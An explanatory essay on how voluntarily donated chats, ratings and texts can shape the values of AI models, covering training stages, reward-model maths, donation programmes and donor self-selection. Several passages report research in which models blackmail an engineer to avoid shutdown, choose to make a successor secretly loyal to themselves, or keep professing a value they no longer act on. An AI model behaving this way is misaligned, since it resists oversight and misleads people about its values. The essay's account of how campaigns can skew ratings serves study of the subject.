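# Voluntary Data Donation as a Way to Shape the Values of AI Models

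## What is data donation, and how can it change a model's values?

Data donation means deliberately giving data about oneself, or made by oneself, for others to use. Patients donate health records for research, and drivers install tracking apps to help a city plan its traffic. The companies and universities that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use donated data to train or test a model. Some donors may simply want a better tool, but others give conversations, ratings or texts because they want future models to behave differently, for example by refusing different requests or giving more weight to people or animals that the donors think models neglect.

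Scholars define data donation differently. Schnurr, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Data Donations*, require that an individual gives the data, that the data concern that individual, that the consent is voluntary and informed, and that the purpose is the common good. They allow payment, and borrow the distinction between paid and voluntary donors from American blood banks. Chen and Pino (2026), in *Me Among Us*, describe donors as people who opt in without immediate compensation. Requiring the data to concern the donor is too narrow for AI training, because it would exclude a donor's own essay on how chatbots should talk about animals. The common-good requirement can't separate public-spirited gifts from partisan ones, because campaigners nearly always believe they serve the common good and their opponents disagree.

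Developers also get much of the same data in other ways. Paid annotators rank answers for a wage, and clients or project managers often decide which values their labels should reflect, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Developers also scrape the web, using software to copy public pages in bulk without asking the people who wrote them. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) points out that chatbot companies collect conversations through their own services and train on them. Users may have accepted the terms of service, but Schnurr and colleagues doubt that this always amounts to informed consent, because people often don't know how much a service collects. A conversation is therefore a donation only if the person decided to give it. In The Regulatory Review's *A New Paradigm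 for Fueling AI for the Public Good*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier likens donating data to giving blood, and recommends it as a source of data for startups and academic laboratories that lack the large companies' other sources.

People can donate four kinds of data. A transcript is the full record of a conversation between a person and a model. A rating is a judgement of a model's answer, either a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. A written text is anything someone composes for models to learn from, such as an essay, a story or a set of principles. People can also add labels or edits to a shared dataset, for instance by marking a passage as hateful or correcting a bad answer that someone else contributed. Transcripts and ratings are often donated together. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, built a browser plugin that lets volunteers share both.

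### How researchers test for values

For the purposes of training, a model's values are the stable patterns in what it favours, refuses and weighs when it answers or acts. Researchers can't observe these values directly, so they infer them from tests. Developers also write down the values they want a model to have, though training may not produce them. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training.

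One kind of test measures opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked their models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration. They drew five answers to each question, had another model (GPT-4o) judge how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and averaged the results. On this definition, a model whose answers mostly support immigration has a pro-immigration value. Two of the authors checked 100 of the judgements by hand and found 92% agreement.

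Other tests measure what a model would do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used Claude to write 4,174 two-option dilemmas. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The model's misalignment score is the share of disloyal or power-seeking choices it makes. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI grade conversations against checklists. For example, when a user challenges an untraceable medical citation, the model should withdraw the claim and not invent a replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) use a test closer to real conduct. They give Claude tools and a fictional job, and watch whether it will, for example, blackmail an engineer to escape shutdown.

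### Where each gift enters training

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Written texts enter at this stage, usually without anyone handing them over, because developers scrape the open web. Ziems and colleagues note that many people don't know their writing is in the data. Someone who publishes an essay hoping that a crawler will find it is donating by the same route.

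Enough text of the right kind does change a model's values. Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch, and the ordinary version chose the misaligned option in 45% of the main set of dilemmas. When they made about 1% of the training text out of synthetic articles, papers and stories in which AI systems behave well, the figure fell to 9%. On dilemmas that none of those documents had covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. But that 1% came to 5.5 billion tokens written by language models, and few groups of volunteers could write that much by hand. Volunteers' labels could be useful at this stage too, for choosing which documents to leave out. A crude blocklist that removed most text about AI lowered the rate on the main set from 45% to 31%, and labels could guide a finer filter.

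Midtraining comes next. The model continues to learn by predicting text, but on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Each document makes up a larger share of this set, so a donated text should have more influence. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them only in the last tenth of training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

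How long such gains last depends on later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught a model to dispatch trading ships, using 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of ship. On new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so researchers who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

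Tice and colleagues found a more persistent effect than Baines's team did. After identical later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, their model trained on the good-AI documents chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The difference between the two teams' results is most likely due to the later data. Tice's team fine-tuned largely on general skills and on other kinds of safety problems, such as requests for dangerous information, which did not contradict the earlier documents, while Baines's team used data that directly contradicted the earlier training. A donated essay that reaches midtraining may therefore lose its effect if later training data includes counterexamples.

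Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, and it begins with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Donated transcripts can be used at this stage, but they convey less about the donor than one might expect. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train the model to produce only the assistant's replies, with the user's words serving as context. So a donated conversation mostly passes on the manners and opinions of the model that answered. Bhatia and colleagues saw this with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. Of the items they sampled from it, 72% were neutral on the topic at hand, and a small Llama model that they fine-tuned on WildChat quickly became much more neutral about immigration. Although the people in those conversations had plenty of opinions, the new model most likely picked up the reticence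 of GPT-3.5, which had answered them.

Donors do contribute the situations that a model learns to respond to. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used only 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and this worked as well as some 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote both sides of those chats, but donors could supply real dilemmas for the user's side. The replies would still need revision. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its replies to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Volunteers who edit a shared dataset, unlike those who donate transcripts, can rewrite poor replies themselves, and the model will learn to imitate what they write.

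Fine-tuning may also be the stage of training that most shapes a model's values. Researchers at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of two Gemini models, applied only the fine-tuning step, and found that the resulting models behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. They don't extend the claim to other companies' models.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When no one can simply check an answer, the scorer is often a reward model trained on preference data, which records which of two answers a person judged better. Donated ratings can help train the reward model, though a lone thumbs-up fits badly because there is no second answer to compare. Developers could also use donated situations and checklists at this stage. When Jagadeesh and colleagues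 devoted 5% of the reinforcement learning data to conversations graded for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, the model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests than one trained without them. OpenAI generated that material by machine, but volunteers could write it.

Volunteers who rate whatever pairs of answers they happen to see may change a model's tone without changing its values. In two widely used preference datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and length, and training on them barely changed the models' stances. They then built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with one method made a model far more supportive of immigration, but another method, which penalises any departure from the fine-tuned model, left its stance unchanged.

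### From votes to rewards

The usual way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as the prevalent approach. If answers A and B have the scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores, so equal scores give 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages match the raters' actual ones. If a share p of raters prefers A, the learned gap is therefore ln(p / (1 − p)).

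Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about eating meat, and 60 prefer A. The gap between the answers' reward scores is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. If 150 campaigners join and all choose A, it now has 210 of 250 votes, or 84%. The gap becomes ln(0.84 / 0.16), or about 1.66, which is about four times as large, even though none of the first 100 people changed their minds. A real reward model uses one network to score all answers, so votes on this question can also affect the scores for similar ones.

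The formula has no term for who voted or how strongly they felt. A 60–40 split may come from a population that hardly cares or from two camps that care a great deal, and the reward model learns 0.41 in both cases.

How much the reward gap affects the model's behaviour depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((rA − rB) / β). Take a model that starts out giving either answer equally often. With β at 1, it ends up matching the raters, giving A 60% of the time before the campaign and 84% after. With β at 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time before the campaign and practically always after, so the campaigners gain almost nothing. A campaign can have a much larger effect when raters are almost evenly split. With β still at 0.1, raising A's share of the votes from 45%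 to 55% increases how often the model gives A from 12% to 88% of the time.

### The dispute over donors

Donors can supply data that developers overlook. Nearly all of the safety data Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models was plain chat, and Kutasov and colleagues largely blame this narrow coverage for the blackmail they later saw when Claude had tools and a task. Every day, people outside the company run into situations that such data doesn't cover. *MonitrLLM* (2026) adds that a rater can prefer an answer that doesn't help the person who asked, so ratings alone hide failures that users would notice. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, invited people in Switzerland to question a chatbot about upcoming ballots and then donate the conversation for training an open model. Of 205 participants, 91.7% agreed. They argue that invented questions can't reproduce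 regional worries or Swiss German phrasing, and that donors would help define what "good" means for a model.

One argument against data donation is that donors may not represent the public. Wildemann and Ambach themselves warn that a complicated interface will mostly attract well-educated users, and that the training data will then reflect only their perspectives. Donors also choose which conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots. These give researchers a view of commercial services that they could hardly get otherwise, but the paper cautions that they are the conversations people were willing to show. On this view, a developer who treats donations as public opinion gives influence to whoever is keenest or best organised. For example, ten thousand donated conversations about a ballot would show what the donors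 asked, but not whether people who didn't donate would have asked the same things or wanted the same answers.

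## Which programmes let people give conversations and ratings to AI developers?

Most people who supply conversations to AI companies do so unintentionally, by using a chatbot whose training setting is on by default. Volunteers have also written conversations for public datasets, installed plugins that share their chats, and published logs from their coding assistants.

### What companies take by default

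*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a paper by the Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues, examines 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The researchers concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thin because its privacy policies don't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon may review and keep users' conversations to improve its AI models. They list Google as offering a way to opt out, but write elsewhere that neither Google nor Meta offers a clear one.

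AI developers typically leave business customers' conversations out of training unless the customer agrees. The conversations they train on by default therefore come mostly from personal accounts and underrepresent use through employers' accounts.

Anthropic was the only one of the six that used to ask users before training on their conversations. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new rules as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes them as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. But under the new policy, Anthropic may train on conversations unless the user turns off the setting that allows it. Anthropic keeps data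 for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

OpenAI's setting for allowing training on ChatGPT conversations, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to the company's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off doesn't stop all training, because voice mode and the extra context collected by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, have separate settings. OpenAI may also train on sessions in a special-access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, whatever the user has chosen. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, opting out doesn't cover conversations under safety review, which the company may use to train the models that enforce its rules.

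Leaving a sharing setting unchanged is weak evidence that someone wants to shape a model. King and colleagues say that most users don't change defaults, especially when the effect is invisible to them. They also argue that OpenAI's wording, which refers to "everyone", appeals to users' guilt. Suppose, for example, that 2% of users are keen to give conversations to influence a model and the other 98% don't care. If sharing is on by default, and all of the keen users and 90% of the indifferent ones leave it on, only 2.2% of the people sharing are keen. If sharing is off by default, and 80% of the keen users and 1% of the indifferent ones switch it on, 62% of the people sharing are keen.

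In the same example, the share of users who contribute falls from about 90% to under 3% when the developer asks first, and those who remain are mostly people promoting a cause. Data collected by default is weak evidence of what people want to give, but it covers far more people who have no agenda.

Users also can't easily donate a single conversation. The main settings cover a whole account, and withholding a conversation is easier than donating one. Both companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from training, and Anthropic won't use a deleted conversation in future training. The closest equivalent to a donate button is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer. If a user has opted out of training and then rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. Someone who wanted to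 donate only selected conversations could therefore turn off the training setting and rate answers only in those conversations. Few people probably use the buttons this way, and a user who only meant to complain about one bad answer may not realise that they are also sending the whole conversation.

### Who judges the conversations

Even when people knowingly share their chats, someone else may decide what a good answer would have been. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to work through real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation attached. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers. According to an instruction guide, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Other internal documents show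 contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

In Project Lily, users supply the situations, but paid workers following the company's guide judge how ChatGPT should respond. Users therefore have no part in these decisions about the model's values, though a donor might expect to contribute both the situation and the judgement. For example, a contractor may use a prompt from someone who enjoys flattery to teach ChatGPT not to flatter.

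The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs the conversations through a filter meant to remove personal information, though the company acknowledges that it misses some. Contractors may also see a summary of the user's earlier questions, which sometimes includes where the person may live. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic confirmed that people also read conversations from users who turn on its training setting, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

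Whether ChatGPT users had agreed to this is in dispute. 404 Media, which broke the story, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had found a mention of human review in OpenAI's policies in 2025, but they had to read six documents to work out the company's practices, which few users would do. Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself, so they, at least, seem not to have expected a human reader. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform people when it collected the conversations, citing a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice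 in another case.

### Company schemes that people join on purpose

Some company programmes, which mainly recruit organisations, require participants to opt in. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites business customers to share their sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic would not otherwise train on these sessions. The stated benefits include better coding.

In December 2024, OpenAI began offering free use of its models to organisations that share the requests their software sends and the answers it receives. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* gives the daily limits as up to 1 million tokens on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, with a quarter of those amounts for customers on the lowest tiers. Whether or not this exchange counts as a donation, firms may accept it to save money rather than to influence the values of AI models.

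It is hard to tell what this sharing has changed in a leading model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says shared content makes models more accurate, more capable and safer, but gives no figures and no example of a behaviour that users' conversations or ratings changed. OpenAI says only that it "may" use a rated conversation, so a donor can't tell whether a particular thumbs-down had any effect.

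### OpenAssistant: volunteers write both sides

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, labelled and ranked conversations for a public dataset created by the open project OpenAssistant. At the time, most public data for training assistants had been generated by other language models. OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write both the user's questions and the assistant's replies, which are the part of a conversation that a model learns to imitate.

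The organisers broke the work into small tasks and arranged the results as trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and more volunteers answered those replies as the user. Any path down the tree from the opening prompt forms one conversation. Each task was a single message, label or ranking, so a volunteer who left after ten minutes still contributed something usable.

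Contributors wrote so many opening prompts that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the full dataset, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, and only 10,968 are complete. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Humans wrote all but 8,576 of the messages.

Volunteers also ranked different replies to the same message by preference. To merge conflicting rankings, the project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts the clearest pairwise majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. A ranking of three replies gives three pairwise preferences, the kind of data needed to train a reward model. But a merged ranking does not show whether the raters nearly all agreed or split almost evenly.

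Several volunteers reviewed each opening prompt before anyone could reply to it. The system automatically deleted messages that more than one person had marked as spam, and moderators examined those labelled as hateful, sexual or revealing personal information. Contributors earned points when others ranked their replies highly and could lose points for downvotes. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them. The team then ran an automatic toxicity detector, which gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 1.97%, compared with 0.57% for those that stayed. This suggests that the moderators caught some abuse, but the test can't show whether they caught slanted opinions. A polite, well-written reply that favoured one side of a political argument would probably have passed moderation.

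The organisers also limited which values volunteers could teach. In their guidelines, they asked for assistant replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and alert to safety. Volunteers were to explain the dangers of a request rather than refuse broad categories of requests, and to decline only illegal or highly inappropriate ones. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed these guidelines closely. The organisers therefore had considerable influence over the result, much as OpenAI does through its contractors' guide, although anyone could inspect OpenAssistant's data.

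The team surveyed volunteers through the project's Discord server and received 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the method over-represented people who used Discord and were active when the survey was announced. However, when they discuss the dataset's limits, they apply the same percentages to "the annotators" as a whole. The survey is good evidence that the most active volunteers were mostly young and male, but weak evidence about people who wrote a few prompts and left. The most active volunteers still had a large effect on the dataset, because a small number of heavy users produced much of it.

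Publicity shaped the dataset too. After English, the most common language was Spanish, which the team attributes to promotion by well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community, including Carlos Santana, whom they thank by name. A few popular people changed who was teaching the model without anyone breaking a rule or coordinating answers.

The resulting models performed fairly well for 2023. The best model built on Falcon-40B, which was also trained on other datasets, averaged 74.4 across seven language-understanding tests, compared with 72.3 for Falcon-40B before fine-tuning. A version trained only on OpenAssistant's top-ranked conversations averaged 74.0. That version also beat ChatGPT on a rating of chat quality, by 1192 to 1110, but scored far lower on HumanEval, a programming test, with 0.09 against 0.72. The paper claims consistent improvements over the original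 models, but the score of the smallest model in its results, Pythia-12B, fell from 60.33 to 60.28.

Reinforcement learning on the volunteers' rankings improved scores on some tests but not others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because the volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. Developers who want to train a model on donated ratings this way may therefore need volunteers to judge that model's own output. The tests mostly measured ability, so they can't show whether the volunteers gave the models better values than paid annotators would have.

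### Sharing conversations with chatbots

Other projects collect conversations that people have with existing models. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let it collect their conversations. It contains over a million conversations, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and researchers must accept its terms before downloading them. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, also offers access in exchange for conversations. Consent is clearer here than when a company collects data by default, because people choose to use a service whose purpose is to collect data. But someone who comes for a free chatbot may have no interest in how future models behave.

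Earlier plugins let people share conversations from their own accounts. ShareGPT collected more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations and published 90,000 of them before its interface shut down. Users had to click to share each conversation, which took effort but meant that they had chosen every one. Don-Yehiya's team designed their plugin, ShareLM, to take less effort. Once a user installs it and accepts the terms, it records conversations on ChatGPT and two common web interfaces for other models. A banner shows that recording is on and lets the user pause it.

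The plugin holds each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete it, rate it or publish it immediately. The server then runs a script to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, and the team checks each new version of the dataset by hand before releasing it. Users can ask for a conversation to be deleted later, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Users can also state their age, country and gender, which would help researchers see who is missing from the dataset.

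After one deliberate decision by the donor, ShareLM therefore shares everything by default unless the donor stops it. This probably gives a fairer picture of ordinary use than asking donors to choose their best conversations, but it also makes each conversation weaker evidence of what the donor wanted a developer to learn. In a trial with ten people, only half said they had used the plugin's window to rate or delete anything.

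The ShareLM collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models, but the plugin did not gather all of them. Most of the datasets in the collection already existed, including WildChat, which has about a million conversations. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the plugin still had few users. They left OpenAssistant out of the collection because humans had written both sides of its conversations.

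*DataClaw*, a tool from 2026, gathers a user's past sessions with Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents and publishes them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. An export can include the user's messages, the agent's replies and reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. DataClaw's makers call it a performance art project. They accuse Anthropic of building its models on freely shared information and then adopting data policies that stop others from doing the same.

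The consent procedure is unusually strict. The user chooses which agents and projects to include, lists words to hide, and exports a copy to their own computer. The tool publishes nothing until the user confirms that they have checked this copy. Software also searches for passwords, email addresses and other secrets, but the makers warn that it will miss some, and it doesn't anonymise images. Donating a coding session can also expose other people, because it can contain a client's name or a colleague's work.

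The *DataClaw* protest may give other developers useful material, but it would do less to spread different values, because the assistant in these logs is often Claude. A developer who fine-tuned a model on them would mostly pass on the habits of a model made by the company the donors are protesting against. The logs could be more useful as a source of realistic situations in which an agent has tools and a task.

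### What each programme is for

None of these programmes aims mainly to change a model's values. OpenAssistant came closest, because its volunteers wrote and ranked the replies, but its organisers mainly wanted to open up alignment research. Someone who wants to change a model's values can give a thumbs-down on ChatGPT or Claude, which reaches the company that trains the model, or contribute to a public dataset, which is open to every developer. In both cases, developers decide whether and how to use the data.

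| Programme | What people give | Who receives it | Payment | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings in ChatGPT and Claude | Eligible chats on a personal account | OpenAI or Anthropic | None | Improve capability and safety |
| Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and Claude | A rating and the whole conversation | OpenAI or Anthropic | None | Improve the product |
| OpenAI's data sharing for organisations | Requests from their software, and the answers | OpenAI | Free tokens for eligible organisations | Improve capability |
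| OpenAssistant | Prompts, replies, labels and rankings | The public | None, only points on a leaderboard | Help alignment research |
| WildChat | Conversations with ChatGPT | Researchers who accept its terms | Free access to ChatGPT | Help research |
| ShareLM | Conversations, with optional ratings and personal details | The public | None | Help research and open models |
| *DataClaw* | Sessions with coding agents | The public | None | Protest against company data policies |

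## Who donates, and how do donors differ from other users?

Donated data can misrepresent ordinary users if the people who donate are unusual, if a few of them supply a large share of the data, or if they leave out some of their conversations. Most of the evidence comes from academic studies, because AI companies publish little about who uses their sharing settings.

### Who takes part

Far more people agree to donate than go through with it. Nearly all of Wildemann and Ambach's Swiss participants agreed to donate, but the decision took only a click or a short form, and they learned afterwards that the donation was simulated. About half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. Another 79 people dropped out before finishing the survey.

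Donating data usually takes more work than agreeing to donate it. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users were willing to donate their data. Only about a third of those who were willing completed the process, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish.

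The most detailed comparison of donors with non-donors is a study of users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US users and offered $20 to anyone who also donated chat logs. Of these, 237 (21%) did. With other traits held equal, single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating. People who had used the service for longer or confided more in chatbots were also more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely. A developer who took these logs as typical would probably overestimate how much users confide in chatbots and how unhappy they are. Donors had to install a browser extension and upload a data file, which the researchers think favoured people who are good with computers.

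The paper's text describes donors as more intense users, but its regression shows that intense users were less likely to donate. Its comparison of donors with other users also leaves out moral and political views, which would matter most for a model's values.

In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 US adults to judge 12 imaginary studies each, all of which involved researchers recording the participant's conversations with a chatbot. People were willing to take part 61% of the time. Anonymity had by far the largest effect on their answers. They were less willing when the conversations were about medical topics rather than film recommendations, and when the data would be stored indefinitely rather than for two months.

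People were more willing to take part when researchers would train the model on their data to personalise its answers than when there would be no training. It made no difference whether OpenAI or a US government agency had developed the model. But everyone in the study had already signed up for paid research on Prolific, so the study probably missed the people who object most to sharing their data.

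### How much each person gives

Most users of WildChat, a free chatbot that collects conversations for research, contribute very little. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users in WildChat's latest release. Nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation, so the remaining 5% or so supplied almost half of the total.

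The researchers also looked at 300 heavy users, picked at random from the 837 WildChat users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These 300 people made up about 0.01% of users but had about 125,000 conversations, or 2.6% of the total. At the same average, all 837 would account for about 7% of the conversations.

The 300 sampled users also cannot include the most active user, who must have had more than 34,000 conversations for the standard deviation of conversations per user to be 247.9. An account that active is probably run by a script or shared by many people.

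When some people donate much more than others, a dataset is less informative than its size suggests. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formula for surveys in which some people count more than others. To find how many equally weighted people would be as informative, it divides the number of people by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the average weight. If every WildChat conversation counts equally, a developer learns about as much about users' opinions from the 2.6 million users as from 140 people who each gave the same amount. This estimate assumes that WildChat's users are otherwise a random sample of the public.

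Karnam and colleagues also built a dataset, InVivoGPT. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, who used their right under European data protection law to request copies of their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. The researchers paid each donor $5 for the conversations and up to $12 in all. The dataset contains 138,000 conversations, spread far more evenly across users than WildChat's. By the same formula, the 300 donors are equivalent to about 130 equal contributors, nearly as many as WildChat's 2.6 million users are.

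The InVivoGPT dataset does not represent ChatGPT users as a whole well. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded light users. Of the donors, 61% were men, 63% were under 35, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. The OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey were also mostly young and male.

### Which conversations people show

InVivoGPT's donors had to submit the conversation file from their export, so they had little chance to pick their best conversations, though they could have deleted some beforehand. These histories contain a lot that people might not choose to publish. Health was the most common topic, at 10%, and donors revealed personal information in 35% of conversations.

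WildChat's heavy users, who knew from the start that their chats would be shared, averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT. Karnam and colleagues argue that people behave differently when they know they are being recorded. That may be right, but WildChat is also a separate website, and people may keep their longer conversations in their own ChatGPT accounts.

The Character.AI donors could choose which conversations to share and remove passages from them. The logs include suicidal thoughts and accounts of abuse, so donors didn't hide everything sensitive, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't see what they had held back. In InVivoGPT, donors could provide, along with their histories, a list of the conversations they had previously shared with other people. Researchers could measure this kind of selection by comparing those conversations with the rest of each history.

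All three kinds of selection may leave traces in the text. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of seven datasets a conversation came from. They gave it only the users' messages and removed giveaways such as the tags that some datasets use to replace names. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. It most easily recognised a dataset of conversations written by paid workers, identifying 86% of them.

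Developers can match datasets on topic and several other categories without removing these differences. Suh and Chang matched pairs of datasets on topic, what users wanted done, how they followed up, and length. Accuracy in telling the datasets apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment can't show that different kinds of people caused the remaining differences, because the datasets also come from different years and involve different chatbots. It also didn't measure values.

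Developers can train and test assistants with user models, which imitate the human side of a conversation. Suh and Chang trained several user models on different datasets, gave them the same goals and had them talk to the same assistant. A classifier could still identify which dataset each model was trained on. Donors' habits can therefore influence an assistant through a user model, even if the assistant never trains on their transcripts.

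### How a small bias becomes a large error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) worked out exactly how much error selection causes. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of all users hold some opinion, but only has data from donors. For each user, let R be 1 if the user donates and 0 if not, and let X be 1 if the user holds the opinion and 0 if not. Let f be the share of users who donate, which is the average of R.

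The share of donors who hold the opinion is the average of R × X across all users, divided by f. The true share is the average of X. Subtracting the second from the first gives

error = (average of R × X − f × average of X) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and X, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. A covariance always equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f then leaves

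error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of X

This is exact, however people came to donate, as long as the donors' recorded opinions are accurate.

Suppose 1,000,000 users are split 50/50 on a question and 10,000 of them donate. Then f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and the standard deviation of X is 0.5. If the correlation between donating and holding the opinion is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.25, so about 75% of donors hold an opinion that 50% of users hold. The usual margin of error for 10,000 responses would be less than one percentage point, so the developer would be very confident in an estimate that is off by about 25 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because having more data makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

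To find out what such a sample is worth, compare it with a random one. A random sample of n people has a typical error of about the standard deviation divided by √n. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for n gives

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × correlation²)

In the example, that comes to about 4, so four randomly chosen users would typically give as accurate an answer as the 10,000 donors.

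A correlation of 0.05 sounds tiny, but it can't exceed about 0.10 when only 1% of people take part and opinion is evenly split. It is easier to judge as a difference in how often each side donates:

| Correlation | Supporters who donate | Opponents who donate | Support among donors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.05% | 0.95% | 52.5% | 404 |
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 60% | 25 |
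| 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 75% | 4 |
| 0.10 | 2% | Almost none | Nearly 100% | 1 |

In the worked example, supporters must be three times as likely to donate as opponents. That would be a large gap for ordinary self-selection, but it is easy to imagine if one side runs a campaign. In the 0.02 row, which is closer to what researchers have seen, supporters are 1.5 times as likely to donate. Single people were roughly that much more likely to donate than others in the Character.AI study. If an opinion affected donation as strongly as being single did, 10,000 donors would be about as informative as 25 random users.

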